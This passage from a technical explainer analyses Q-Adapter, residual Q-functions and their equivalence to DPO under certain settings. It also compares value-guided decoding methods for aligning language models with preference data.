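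In the first preprint, Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest two alternatives. A developer with enough memory can run a second copy of the base model alongside the first, or start Q_θ from a different pre-trained model and train all its weights. That model would have to share the base model's vocabulary, since the customised policy adds the two models' outputs token by token.

If the LoRA corrections start at zero, as they normally do, Q_θ begins as the base model's own logits, which already rank the possible next tokens sensibly. This assumes that Q_θ uses the model's ordinary output layer, as the code for the later version of the paper does. The first preprint describes an extra linear layer, the output head, which turns the network's final internal representation into Q-values, but the later version doesn't mention one. A new layer of that kind would need more than 500 million weights, because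 Llama 3 represents each position by 4,096 numbers and has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The preprint reports only about 6 million trainable parameters in total, so the head can't be a new, fully trained layer of that size.

### Settings and sensitivity tests

The two versions of the paper use quite different settings and different base models, Llama-3 8B in the first and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the second.

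| Setting | What it controls | First preprint | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | How much later rewards count | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| β (α̃ in the paper) | Entropy bonus and the temperature of the softmax | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| α₀ | Weight on the base model's log-probabilities | 1 | 0.01 |
| η (β in the paper) | Strength of the L2 penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At γ = 0.99, a reward 200 tokens ahead counts for 13% of its value. But the Bradley-Terry sum gives every token's reward full weight, so the loss gives late tokens more weight than the objective does. Setting γ to 1 removes this mismatch.

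The change in α₀ and β is much larger. Their ratio, which is the exponent on the base model's probabilities, fell from 10 to 0.01. With an exponent of 0.01, the base model's term favours a token with a probability of 0.999 over one with a probability of one in a million by a factor of just 1.15. That is far too little to keep a model from writing nonsense, so choosing sensible tokens depends almost entirely on Q_θ.

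If the residual Q-function starts as the base model's logits, the customised model before training is π₁ raised to the power 1.01 (and normalised), which is almost exactly the base model. On this reading, the customised model gets most of the base model's knowledge from the adapter's starting weights, as in any other LoRA fine-tune, and very little from the separate log π₁ term.

Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute Q-Adapter's resistance to forgetting partly to the presence of the frozen model at inference. Q-Adapter does forget less than the baselines in their main results, but they don't report testing whether the frozen model is responsible, which would require removing its term and training and running the adapter alone.

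To test other values of α₀, they first trained the Llama model further on preferences for helpful answers, then customised it with preferences for harmless ones. They used GPT-4o to compare the customised model's responses with those of a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Between 0.001 and 0.03, raising α₀ generally kept more helpfulness but gave less harmlessness, as the theory predicts. At 0.1, training could become unstable. They used 0.01 for most experiments and concluded that the exact choice matters little within a suitable range.

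That range depends on the other settings. In the first preprint, Li, Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1, and α₀ = 1 gave the most helpful and least harmless model. With their listed β of 0.1, the exponent ranged from 0.5 to 10. The instability at α₀ = 0.1 in the later version therefore can't reflect a general limit on α₀. A developer who changes β or the adapter's starting point would need to tune α₀ again.

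Li, Zhang and colleagues tested η by scoring models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Models trained with the penalty scored higher than models without it, and scores varied little for values of η from 0.01 to 1.0. The researchers conclude that the penalty stabilises training. But MMLU measures how much general knowledge a model has kept, so it wouldn't show whether a stronger penalty also weakens what the model learns from the comparisons.

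### What each pipeline has to train and run

RLHF with PPO needs several networks during training but only one afterwards, while Q-Adapter needs little during training and more afterwards.

| | RLHF with PPO | Q-Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Trains | A reward model, then a policy and a critic | One adapter |
| Holds in memory during the main stage | Policy, critic, reward model and frozen reference | Frozen base model and adapter |
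| Learns from | Comparisons, then scores for responses the policy writes | Comparisons only |
| Runs for each token in use | The policy, once | The base network, twice |
| Stores while writing | One key-value cache | Two key-value caches |

The four networks in the PPO column don't have to be four full-sized copies. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained their PPO baseline as a LoRA module with the base model as reference, and in such a set-up the policy and the reference can share one set of frozen weights. They trained a separate reward model for it on the same comparisons. Sharing weights narrows the gap in memory, but PPO still has more to train and has to generate responses.

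Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Q-Adapter for three passes through the data in about 10 hours on four Nvidia RTX 4090s, which are graphics cards for home computers. To save memory, they stored the base model's weights as 8-bit integers and cut each training text off at 512 tokens. The first preprint reports about 8 hours on the same hardware and says that a single card with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough if it processes one example at a time and adds up the gradients. Q-Adapter is therefore affordable to train, but the researchers don't give training times for PPO, so we can't tell how much time it saves.

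Much of the saving isn't specific to residual Q-functions either. DPO also learns from comparisons without a reward model, a critic or generated responses. When it is trained with LoRA, the LoRA weights can be merged into the base model, so each token takes only one forward pass. Q-Adapter needs an extra pass per token, so it is worth using over DPO only if it gives better results.

In principle, Q-Adapter also allows repeated customisation, with each customised model serving as the base for the next adapter, but the experiments cover only one round. If the adapters stay separate, each round adds another forward pass per token.

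### Does skipping the reward model reduce error?

Li, Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for not fitting r₂ first. Fitting it takes extra computation, and a reward model trained on a finite number of pairs may contain errors that make Q̂ inaccurate. The first reason is clearly right, but the second needs closer examination.

Errors in a reward model do carry over to Q̂. In the two-token example, estimating the reward for "ac" as 2.2 instead of 2 raises Q̂ for a from 1.434 to 1.612. But Q-Adapter learns from the same finite set of pairs. If label noise makes its implied reward for "ac" 2.2, with 0 for the other responses as before, it arrives at the same wrong value of 1.612. The one-to-one correspondence counts against the argument here, because an error in r₂ is always an error in Q̂, whichever the network represents.

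The direct method can avoid the error of the second stage. After fitting r₂, a developer still has to solve the Bellman equation over a very large number of possible texts, which for a large model means training another network to approximate the solution. Q-Adapter doesn't need this step, because any Q_θ satisfies the Bellman equation exactly for the reward it implies. This seems a better argument for Q-Adapter than the one about finite data.

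The two-stage method keeps the reward fixed while Q̂ is learned, which avoids the moving target that Hejna and Sadigh identified as a source of instability. A developer can also use the reward model to score new responses, including ones unlike any in the comparisons, and train Q̂ on those scores. Q-Adapter, by contrast, computes its loss only on responses in the dataset. Tokens that never appear in those responses affect the loss only through V̂, so their values depend heavily on how well the network generalises.

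A direct test of which effect is larger would fit r₂ to the same pairs, solve for Q̂ with the same base model and settings, and compare the result with Q-Adapter. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not run this experiment. Their closest comparison is the PPO baseline, which uses a reward model trained on the same data and mostly did worse than Q-Adapter. But PPO also optimises on responses sampled from the model being trained, and it weights the base model's log-probabilities by β, where Q-Adapter uses a separate α₀. Its lower scores could come from any of these differences, so they don't show that fitting a reward model first adds error.

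## When the two approaches have the same solution

Under certain conditions, Q-Adapter, DPO and standard RLHF have the same target policy, and Q-Adapter and DPO also minimise the same loss. Published papers prove parts of this, and the rest follows from the definitions in a few lines of algebra. The settings in both versions of the Q-Adapter paper violate some of these conditions.

### Residual values under a KL penalty

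The customised policy is also, as noted earlier, the best one for the reward r₂ + α₀ log π₁ with an entropy bonus of weight β. If α₀ = β and γ = 1, the equations for Q̂ become

Q̂(s, a) = r₂(s, a) + V̂(s′)

V̂(s) = β log Σₐ π₁(a|s) exp(Q̂(s, a)/β)

These are the Bellman equations for KL-penalised training on r₂ with the base model as reference. So if r₂ is a reward model's score, Q̂ is the optimal Q-function of ordinary RLHF. It differs from the Q∗ in *From r to Q* only because Q∗ also includes β log π₁ for the token just chosen. In the Canberra example, Q∗ was 0.82 and −0.60 for the two cities, while Q̂ is 1 and 0. Both conventions give a V of 0.85 and a policy that assigns "Canberra" a probability of 94.5%.

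If α₀ and β differ, we can split the reward and the entropy bonus for each token another way:

r₂ + α₀ log π₁ − β log π = r₂ − α₀ log(π/π₁) − (β − α₀) log π

The average of this over the policy's choices is a KL penalty with weight α₀ plus an extra entropy bonus with weight β − α₀. In the two-token example, V̂ after b was 0 because no reward follows b. With β = 1 and α₀ = 0.5, it rises to 0.347, which is 0.5 times the entropy of choosing c or d with equal probability. If α₀ is larger than β, the extra term is negative and the policy loses reward for spreading its probability.

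Neither version of Q-Adapter has α₀ = β. The first preprint's settings amount to a KL weight of 1 and an entropy weight of −0.9. The later version's amount to 0.01 and 0.99, respectively, so nearly all the regularisation is an entropy bonus that doesn't depend on the base model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this bonus could reach 11.6 per token, and its total can be larger for longer responses. Q-Adapter learns r₂ under the same settings, so the implied rewards can offset the bonus and the trained model won't necessarily ramble. Because of the bonus, however, Q-Adapter's r₂ isn't interchangeable with a standard reward model's score.

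### Keeping r₁ and staying close to π₁

Li, Zhang and colleagues present their objective as an alternative to a KL penalty. They write the KL-penalised objective as r₂ plus β log π₁ plus an entropy bonus, and their own as r₂ plus λr₁ plus the same bonus. The only difference they see is that theirs has r₁ in place of log π₁.

That difference disappears at the optimum, given their own premise that the base model is optimal for r₁. The premise supplies two expressions for Q₁, namely r₁(s, a) + γV₁(s′) and α₁ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s). Setting them equal and multiplying by λ gives

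λr₁(s, a) = α₀ log π₁(a|s) + λV₁(s) − γλV₁(s′)

The last two terms are potential-based shaping, which means adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step's reward for some function Φ of the state, called the potential. Here Φ is −λV₁. In the discounted sum over a response, the intermediate values cancel and V₁ is zero at the end, so only λV₁ at the prompt is left. No policy can change the prompt, so r₁ and log π₁ lead to the same optimal policy. If α₀ = β, that policy is the one KL-penalised training aims for.

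The two-token example illustrates the shaping numerically. In that example, the base model gave every option a probability of 0.5, and we set λ = α₁ = 1.

| Reward | For a | For c after a | Total for "ac" | Total for "bd" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ = 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r₁ = −5 for a, then +5 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| log π₁ | −0.693 | −0.693 | −1.386 | −1.386 |

The rewards for single tokens differ a lot, but their totals over a response differ only by a constant that is the same for every response. So maximising any of these rewards together with r₂ gives the same customised model.

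Li, Zhang and colleagues report that their KL-penalised baselines forget more as training goes on. They attribute this to those methods optimising the log π₁ term on only a limited number of training samples. The same is true of Q-Adapter, whose loss also contains log π₁ only at positions in the training responses. Q-Adapter does still use the frozen model when it generates text. This can matter even though the objectives agree, but the log π₁ term has little influence at the later version's settings.

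Wang and colleagues, in *Residual Policy Gradient*, use the same algebra in the opposite direction, to interpret the KL penalty as a reward for the old task and not only a way to keep the new model from drifting. They require that the prior policy is optimal for its old reward with an entropy bonus, that the new training uses the same entropy weight, and that the old reward counts at full weight. The last two conditions only fix λ at 1. With other entropy weights the equivalence still holds, at λ = β/α₁. For language models, they treat human text as the behaviour of an agent that is optimal for some unknown reward, and the original model as an approximation to that agent. Standard RLHF then maximises the unknown reward plus the new one.

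Wang and colleagues proposed tuning the two weights separately and tested this on three simulated robots, each with an added requirement. "KL PPO" keeps the two weights equal and "Residual PPO" doesn't. The table gives the average total of the old and new rewards over 500 episodes, using the best checkpoints from five training runs.

| Robot and new requirement | Prior policy, unchanged | KL PPO | Residual PPO | Trained on both rewards |
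|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah: limit the hind leg's angle | 5,357 | 5,419 | 5,488 | 5,556 |
| Hopper: jump higher | 5,134 | 3,864 | 4,401 | 5,143 |
| Ant: also move sideways | 4,875 | 4,019 | 5,568 | 6,185 |

Wang and colleagues point out that KL PPO should in theory have done best, since it optimises exactly the sum of the two rewards. They attribute its results to the failed assumptions, but its KL penalty may simply have been too weak. On the Ant, KL PPO used a weight of 0.0001, taken from the prior policy's training, which is close to no penalty at all, while Residual PPO used a weight of 0.01 on log π₁. The paper doesn't report a run with both weights at 0.01, which would show whether separating them helps or whether the weak penalty explains the difference. On the Hopper, both methods did worse than leaving the prior policy unchanged. On the Ant, Residual PPO got its higher total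 mostly by moving sideways, and its reward for the original task fell from 4,581 to 1,341.

### DPO, first by response and then by token

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derive DPO from the formula for the best policy over whole responses. Taking its logarithm and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π∗(y|x)/π₁(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the difference between two responses. Replacing π∗ with a trainable policy π gives the DPO loss

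L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₁(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₁(y⁻|x)))]

This is the ordinary reward-model loss, with the score replaced by β times the log-ratio, which is called the implicit reward. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by the probability of the wrong ordering under the current implicit reward, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have little effect. When Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

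The derivation treats a response as one big choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues repeat it in *From r to Q* for one token at a time. They solve the Bellman equation for the reward, as in the inverse Bellman step:

r(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − β log π₁(a|s) − V∗(s′)

The best policy satisfies β log π∗(a|s) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s). Substituting this for Q∗ gives

r(s, a) = β log(π∗(a|s)/π₁(a|s)) + V∗(s) − V∗(s′)

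When we add up the rewards over a response, the intermediate values cancel in pairs (the sum telescopes). V∗ is zero at the end, so the only value left is V∗ at the prompt, which is the β log Z(x) of the first derivation. Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt, so this value cancels too, and the result is the same DPO loss.

In the Canberra example, β times the log-ratio is 0.15 for "Canberra" and −0.85 for "Sydney". Adding V∗ = 0.85 to each recovers the scores of 1 and 0. The difference between the two answers is 1 with or without V∗.

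The token-level version requires γ = 1, a shared starting point and complete responses. If people compared unfinished responses, V∗ would generally differ between the two stopping points and so would not cancel. Under these conditions, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that DPO can represent the preferences produced by any token-level reward, even one that gives reward at every token. Training on whole responses therefore loses nothing, at least when neither the data nor the network is a limitation.

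### The Q-Adapter loss telescopes too

The same steps work for Q-Adapter. The formula for the customised policy π̃ gives

Q_θ(s, a) = β log π̃(a|s) − α₀ log π₁(a|s) + V̂(s)

and the reward that Q_θ implies is therefore

r₂(s, a; θ) = β log π̃(a|s) − α₀ log π₁(a|s) + V̂(s) − γV̂(s′)

Summing over the T tokens of a response, with s₀ as the prompt and V̂ equal to zero at the end,

R = β log π̃(y|x) − α₀ log π₁(y|x) + V̂(s₀) + (1 − γ)(V̂(s₁) + … + V̂(s_T₋₁))

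With γ = 1, the last term vanishes. V̂(s₀) is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the gap. Without the L2 penalty, the Q-Adapter loss is then

−E[log σ(β log(π̃(y⁺|x)/π̃(y⁻|x)) − α₀ log(π₁(y⁺|x)/π₁(y⁻|x)))]

and if α₀ = β, this is exactly the DPO loss. V̂ has gone, and so have all the sums over the vocabulary that Q-Adapter computes to find it.

We can check this with the partly trained network from the earlier example, which had a Q-value of 1 for a, 1 for c after a, and 0 elsewhere. Its implied rewards for "ac" were 0.380 and 1, which total 1.380. The customised policy gives a, and then c, a probability of 0.731 where the base model gives 0.5, so each log-ratio is 0.380. Adding V̂(s₀) = 0.620 to their sum gives 1.380 again. Both methods give 0.380 for "ad", so the gap between "ac" and "ad" is 1 under both.

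Wang and colleagues propose the version with two separate weights as an improvement on DPO and call it Decomposed-DPO. They cite Q-Adapter as evidence for it but treat the two as different designs. They say that putting log π₁ into the value update makes Q-Adapter more data-efficient and stable. The calculation shows that the two losses are equal for every policy when γ = 1 and there is no L2 penalty. Any advantage in stability then has to come from the penalty or from how the network represents the policy.

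The later version of Q-Adapter has γ = 1 but α₀ = 0.01 and β = 1. The base model's term almost vanishes from the loss, which is then close to a comparison of the two responses' raw log-probabilities under π̃. If the preferred response has 150 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the base model's log-probability averages −1 per token in both, then initializing Q_θ as the base model's logits gives an initial gap of about −50. The model therefore begins by predicting the wrong choice with near certainty. DPO starts with a gap of 0 for every pair, since π and π₁ are still equal. The Q-Adapter code makes the initial gap much smaller by dividing it by the padded length of the sequences, so at 512 tokens −50 becomes about −0.1.

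### What a discount factor below 1 changes

The first preprint used γ = 0.99, so the leftover term remains. It equals 0.01 times the sum of the values at the intermediate states, so it grows with the length of the response. If V̂ averages 3, the term is about 6 for a response of 200 tokens and about 3 for one of 100. That difference alone would raise the predicted probability that the longer response is preferred from 50% to 95%.

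The leftover also lets training lower the preference loss a little without changing what the model writes. Suppose the network raises Q_θ by the same amount c for every token in some intermediate state. This doesn't change the softmax, so the policy stays the same. But the implied reward for the token chosen in that state rises by c, the previous token's reward falls by 0.99c, and the response's total rises by 0.01c. With γ = 1, the two changes would cancel exactly.

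### What comparisons can identify

Perfect data would give the exact share of people who prefer each response to every other response to the same prompt. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, these shares determine the differences between those responses' scores. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the shares nor, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues show, the best policy.

Such data would determine token-level rewards only up to shaping. *From r to Q* defines two token-level rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping, and equivalent rewards give the same preferences and the same best policy. For text the converse also holds, so rewards with the same totals can differ only by shaping. Let r and r′ be two token-level rewards that give every complete response the same total. For any partial text s, let Φ(s) be the sum of r′ − r over the tokens written so far. This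 is well defined because only one sequence of tokens produces s. If the next token extends s to s′, then r′ − r for that token is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This difference is shaping, and Φ is zero at the start and at the end. If the totals differ by a constant, the same argument works with Φ starting at minus that constant.

The argument can fail when different routes lead to the same state, as in a board game. The differences accumulated along two routes might not match, and then no function of the state alone would describe both.

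Shaping lowers V̂(s) and every Q̂(s, a) by Φ(s), so the advantage, Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s), stays the same. With γ = 1 and fixed settings, complete preference data would therefore determine the optimal advantages and the policy, but not the reward for each token or the level of Q̂.

In the two-token example, the score is 2 for "ac" and 0 for every other response. The table shows three of the many reward functions that fit the same preferences. The first gives its reward at the end of the response. The second gives a reward for "a" before the second token and subtracts it if that token is "d". The third is DPO's implicit reward.

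| Token or response | Paid at the end | Paid in advance | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 0.48 |
| c after a | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |
| d after a | 0 | −2 | −1.43 |
| b | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| c or d after b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for "ac" | 2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Total for "ad", "bc" or "bd" | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |

The gap between "ac" and the other responses is 2 in every column, and the best policy is the same, even though the second column alone would suggest that the token "a" deserves no credit and the third that it deserves all of it. The implicit reward is the member of the family for which V̂ is zero in every state, so each token's reward equals its residual advantage, Q̂ − V̂. This does not establish whether those advantages are a good measure of credit.

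This result also fails when the discount factor is below 1. People's choices depend on undiscounted totals, while the policy maximises discounted ones, so the timing of a reward affects the policy but not the choices. Even perfect preference data would therefore leave the policy undetermined. With γ = 0.99, Q̂ for a is 1.42 if the reward comes at the end and 1.44 if it comes in advance. The difference is tiny over two tokens but can be large in a long response.

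### How the L2 penalty chooses among equivalent rewards

Q-Adapter's L2 penalty determines which of these equivalent rewards it learns. For a response of T tokens with a fixed total reward R, the penalty is smallest when every token has reward R/T, because moving a little reward from a token with more to a token with less lowers the sum of squares. The penalty is then ηR²/T, compared with ηR² when one token has the whole reward. Because an even spread minimizes the penalty regardless of why people preferred the response, an even spread of implied rewards doesn't show which words they liked.

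At γ = 1, evening out the rewards doesn't have to change the policy. The network can do it by shifting all the Q-values in a state together, and the preference term doesn't react to that. Suppose the network can make these shifts freely and each prompt has one pair of responses. Tokens that both responses share at the beginning then get zero reward, and the lowest possible penalty for a gap g is

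ηg²/N

where N is the number of tokens in the two responses together after they part. In the pair about Canberra and Sydney, N is 4, and with η = 0.1 the formula gives the same best gap as before, 2.13.

So with γ = 1 and α₀ = β, a flexible enough Q-Adapter is DPO plus a penalty on the squared gap. The penalty could matter for forgetting, because DPO's loss alone does not limit the gap for any β. With the penalty, for η = 0.1 and N = 400, the gap in a consistently labelled pair settles at about 5.8, where the predicted preference is already 99.7%. Adding a similar penalty to DPO might have a similar effect without a residual Q-function.

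### What can still differ in practice

Even when DPO and Q-Adapter have the same optimum, they can start in different places. DPO starts at the base model. If Q_θ begins as the base model's logits, Q-Adapter starts at the base model's probabilities raised to the power (α₀ + 1)/β and normalised. This power is close to 1 in the later settings. With α₀ = β = 1, where the loss would match DPO's, it is 2, so Q-Adapter would start with much sharper probabilities than the base model's. A developer who wants both DPO's objective and its starting point would have to initialise Q_θ at zero, which a plain LoRA copy of the model doesn't do.

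Real datasets are also far from complete. They usually have one or a few pairs per prompt, and the loss constrains only the gap within each pair. The implicit rewards of both the preferred and the rejected response can therefore fall while the gap between them grows. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues observed this during DPO on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model they had first fine-tuned on example summaries.

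They explain the decline with an identity. Averaged over text the base model writes, the implicit reward equals −β KL(π₁ ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policies differ. If the base model was fine-tuned on the preferred responses and matches their distribution, the average implicit reward of those responses has to fall. The probability they lose goes to responses that nobody compared. The Q-Adapter loss with γ = 1 doesn't prevent this, since it also depends only on the gap. Where the probability ends up depends on how each network generalises, and a frozen model plus an adapter may well generalise differently from a single fine-tuned model.

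RLHF with a separate reward model reaches the same solution as DPO only if the reward network can represent the right scores and PPO finds the best policy for them. RLHF also trains on newly generated responses, not only on the dataset. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues call it largely an open or empirical question whether DPO works better than fitting a reward and then optimising a policy. The algebraic results can't settle this, because they all concern exact solutions, which no training run reaches.

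## Residual values learned from a reward model and used during generation

A developer who already has a reward model can use it to learn a residual Q-function, so the two aren't strict alternatives. A second network learns from the reward model's scores to estimate how promising each partial response is, and its estimates adjust the base model's next-token probabilities during generation. Researchers call this value-guided decoding. It aims for much the same result as RLHF without changing the base model's weights.

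### From finished responses to values for partial ones

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The base model π₁ writes responses to a set of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. A value network, also called a prefix scorer, reads each partial response (a prefix) and learns to predict the score that the finished response received.
4. During generation, the value network evaluates the text with each candidate token appended, and the program draws the next token with probability proportional to π₁(a|s) exp(V(s′)/β).

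Here s′ is again the text with token a appended. This is the formula for the customised policy with α₀ = β, except that V(s′) replaces Q̂(s, a). The two are interchangeable because the reward model adds its score only at the end, so the value of choosing a token equals the value of the resulting text.

An earlier method called ARGS skips step 3 and applies the reward model directly to partial responses, although a standard reward model is trained only on complete ones. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) reports that ARGS had a win rate of only 26.9% against a DPO-trained model, with GPT-4 as the judge and ties counted as half a win. Another method, Transfer-Q, extends each of ten candidate tokens by 20 more tokens before scoring it. Its win rate was 33.7%, and it took 130 seconds to generate 128 tokens.

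### Expected and soft-optimal values

Suppose half of the base model's continuations of some prefix score 2 and the other half score 0. A network trained with squared error will predict the average, 1, which is the expected value under the base model.

The residual value V̂ is higher. With α₀ = β and γ = 1, exp(V̂(s)/β) is the average of exp(V̂(s′)/β) over the base model's next tokens. Applying this repeatedly until the response ends gives

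V̂(s) = β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

where E averages over the ways the base model might finish the text. For our prefix at β = 1, this is log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.434, the same number that the two-token example gave for "a". Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯* (pronounced "Q-sharp"), call this the optimal KL-regularised value and point out a practical benefit. The Bellman equation has disappeared, so a network can learn the value from samples whose targets never change.

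The two numbers differ because the expected value is calculated as if the base model will finish the response. The guided model will actually finish it, and it will favour the continuations that score 2. The soft-optimal value accounts for this and subtracts the KL penalty for favouring them.

The gap depends on β and on how much the scores vary. When β is large, it is roughly the variance of the scores divided by 2β. For our prefix, the soft-optimal value is 1.05 at β = 10 and 1.93 at β = 0.1. If the gap is the same for every candidate token, it cancels in the softmax, so both values give the same policy.

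Using the wrong value can make the result only slightly worse. In the two-token example, the expected values are 1 for "a" and 0 for "b". A model guided by them writes "ac" 64% of the time instead of 71%, and its score minus the KL penalty is 0.937, compared with an optimum of 0.954.

Zhou and colleagues constructed a case where the loss is much larger. One branch always earns 0.1. The other earns 1 if the base model makes a choice that it makes only 5% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The expected values are 0.1 and 0.05, so guidance by the expected value favours the first branch. At β = 0.1, the second branch is better, with a soft-optimal value of 0.70. If the base model takes each branch half of the time, guidance by the expected value earns 0.44 on average and guidance by the soft-optimal value earns almost 1. As β shrinks further, the average reward under expected-value guidance falls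 to 0.1.

They also state that guidance by the expected value can be further from the base model in this example. Their proof includes only the divergence at the first choice. Taking the 5% option every time adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the soft-optimal policy's divergence, so their conclusion holds only if the base model takes the better branch more than 20 times as often as the other.

### Guidance by the expected value

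Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use the expected value. They prove that it gives the best choice of the next token if the base model generates everything after it, and they acknowledge that this problem is more restrictive than the one RLHF and DPO solve. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, present the same formula as the solution for whole responses, but the examples above show that this is not true in general.

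Mudgal and colleagues train their prefix scorer in two ways. One adapts FUDGE, an earlier method for steering text, and trains the scorer to predict the final score from every prefix. The other, CD-Q, uses the final score only at the last token. For earlier prefixes, the target is the average of the scorer's own predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. CD-Q can therefore learn from responses that the base model didn't write.

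*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects to the direct regression because it fits each prefix's value to the score of a single continuation, when the value should be an average over many. With enough data, minimizing squared error recovers that average, so the single scores add noise but don't make the target wrong. The paper instead requires only that an aggregate of the predicted values in a response match the response's score, and reports better value estimates as a result. A network could meet that requirement by putting the whole score on the last token, so the loss alone doesn't determine the values of earlier prefixes.

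Mudgal and colleagues ran their experiments on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and compared methods by how much they gained for a given KL divergence. To give DPO similar information to the other methods, they trained it on freshly sampled pairs ranked with the known reward. Token-by-token guidance did better than PPO and DPO when the reward was simply the length of the response, but offered little improvement over them when the reward was a model of helpfulness and harmlessness.

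A blockwise version did better on that second task. It samples K continuations of, say, 32 tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats. It uses only the ranking of the values, so their scale doesn't matter. On length, K = 6 did about as well as best-of-50, which samples 50 whole responses and keeps the best. On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise guidance clearly beat PPO but fell short of best-of-K.

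The prefix scorers lost some of what the reward model had learned. On held-out pairs of complete responses, where a correct value would equal the reward model's score, the reward model picked the preferred response 70.9% of the time and the two prefix scorers about 63%. Mudgal and colleagues suspect noisy training data. The loss in accuracy is an example of the second-stage error that Q-Adapter avoids.

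Han and colleagues learn the expected value with TD(λ), which mixes the final score with the network's later predictions, much as generalised advantage estimation does. At each step they evaluate only the k most likely tokens and assign the average of those k values to the rest. They tested the method on summarisation with 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, using three separate rewards and GPT-4 as judge. It won against PPO 64.8% of the time on faithfulness to the source, 59.3% on covering the main ideas and 56.2% on conciseness. Against best-of-128, it won 49.1% of the time on average.

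In a chat task, generation guided by the value network beat DPO 55% of the time. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations on varied topics, it scored 4.29, against 3.91 for DPO and 3.38 for the base model. Extra data could explain part of the difference, because DPO learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, while the value network learned from a reward model's scores for new responses. The chat results for PPO are also weak evidence, since Han and colleagues couldn't get PPO to train stably after trying three codebases and more than 20 settings.

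Expected values have the advantage of adding up across rewards. Suppose one reward gives 2 to half of the continuations and a second reward gives 2 to the other half, so every continuation earns 2 in total. The expected values are 1 and 1, which correctly add up to 2. The soft-optimal values at β = 1 are 1.434 each, which add up to 2.87. A developer can therefore train one expected-value network per reward and choose the weights later, as both groups did.

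### Guidance by the soft-optimal value

Zhou and colleagues learn the full distribution of final scores the base model would reach from each prefix, and compute the soft-optimal value from it. The distribution doesn't depend on β, so one network works for any β. For math problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, the distribution reduces to p, the probability that the base model will answer correctly.

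Guidance leads to prefixes that the base model rarely writes, so training only on the base model's own responses covers them poorly. Later rounds of training address this by having the guided model start each response and the base model finish it from a random point. The scores are still samples of what the base model would achieve, but from prefixes that occur during guided generation.

With right-or-wrong scores, both kinds of guidance can use the same probability p of a right answer and differ only in the formula they apply to it. If one candidate token leaves a 90% chance of a right answer and another leaves 50%, then at β = 0.1 the expected value multiplies the odds in favour of the first token by e⁴, or about 55, while the soft-optimal value multiplies them by 1.8. If the chances are 1% and 0.1%, the expected value multiplies the odds by 1.09 and the soft-optimal value by 9.6. The expected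 value therefore favours the better token too strongly when success is likely and hardly at all when it is rare.

This fits the results on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (primary school) and MATH (secondary school competitions). A value network with 1 billion parameters guided models with 8 billion. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the KL divergence from the base model.

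| Base model and test | Base alone | Expected value | Soft-optimal value | KL, expected | KL, soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Accuracy is 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than with the expected value, but the divergence is less than half as large in every row. Some of this improvement comes from the loss and the data rather than the formula. On validation problems, replacing the squared error with a loss suited to right-or-wrong scores added 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and the second round of data added about another point on each.

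Rare successes are still hard to learn from. Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and dropped the questions where all 16 were right or all were wrong. If the base model solves a question 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing all 16 times, and the question is then dropped.

Zhou and colleagues compare their method with PPO or DPO only on an artificial task, not on mathematics. In this task, a small GPT-2 model has to find the way to a goal through a graph with d paths leading from its centre. Ordinary training teaches the model to pick a path at random, which is right 1/d of the time. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, didn't improve on that. DPO lowered the probability of right and wrong paths alike and ended with an accuracy of zero. Guidance by the soft-optimal value and guidance by the expected value both came close to 100%.

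### Token-level rewards without a scalar reward model

GenARM guides a frozen model in the same way but trains on the comparisons themselves. Its reward for a token is log π_r(a|s), where π_r is a second language model, and its loss is

−E[log σ(β_r log π_r(y⁺|x) − β_r log π_r(y⁻|x))]

with β_r as a fixed scale. This is the loss derived earlier for Q-Adapter with γ = 1 and no L2 penalty, if we also set α₀ to zero. The program then draws each token with probability proportional to π₁(a|s) π_r(a|s)^(1/β).

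Since the base model doesn't appear in the loss, the same π_r can guide different base models that share its vocabulary. But the values can't reflect what a particular base model is likely to write. With ideal training at β_r = 1, log π_r is the soft advantage for the reward alone, so GenARM uses the same shortcut that did badly in the parking experiment.

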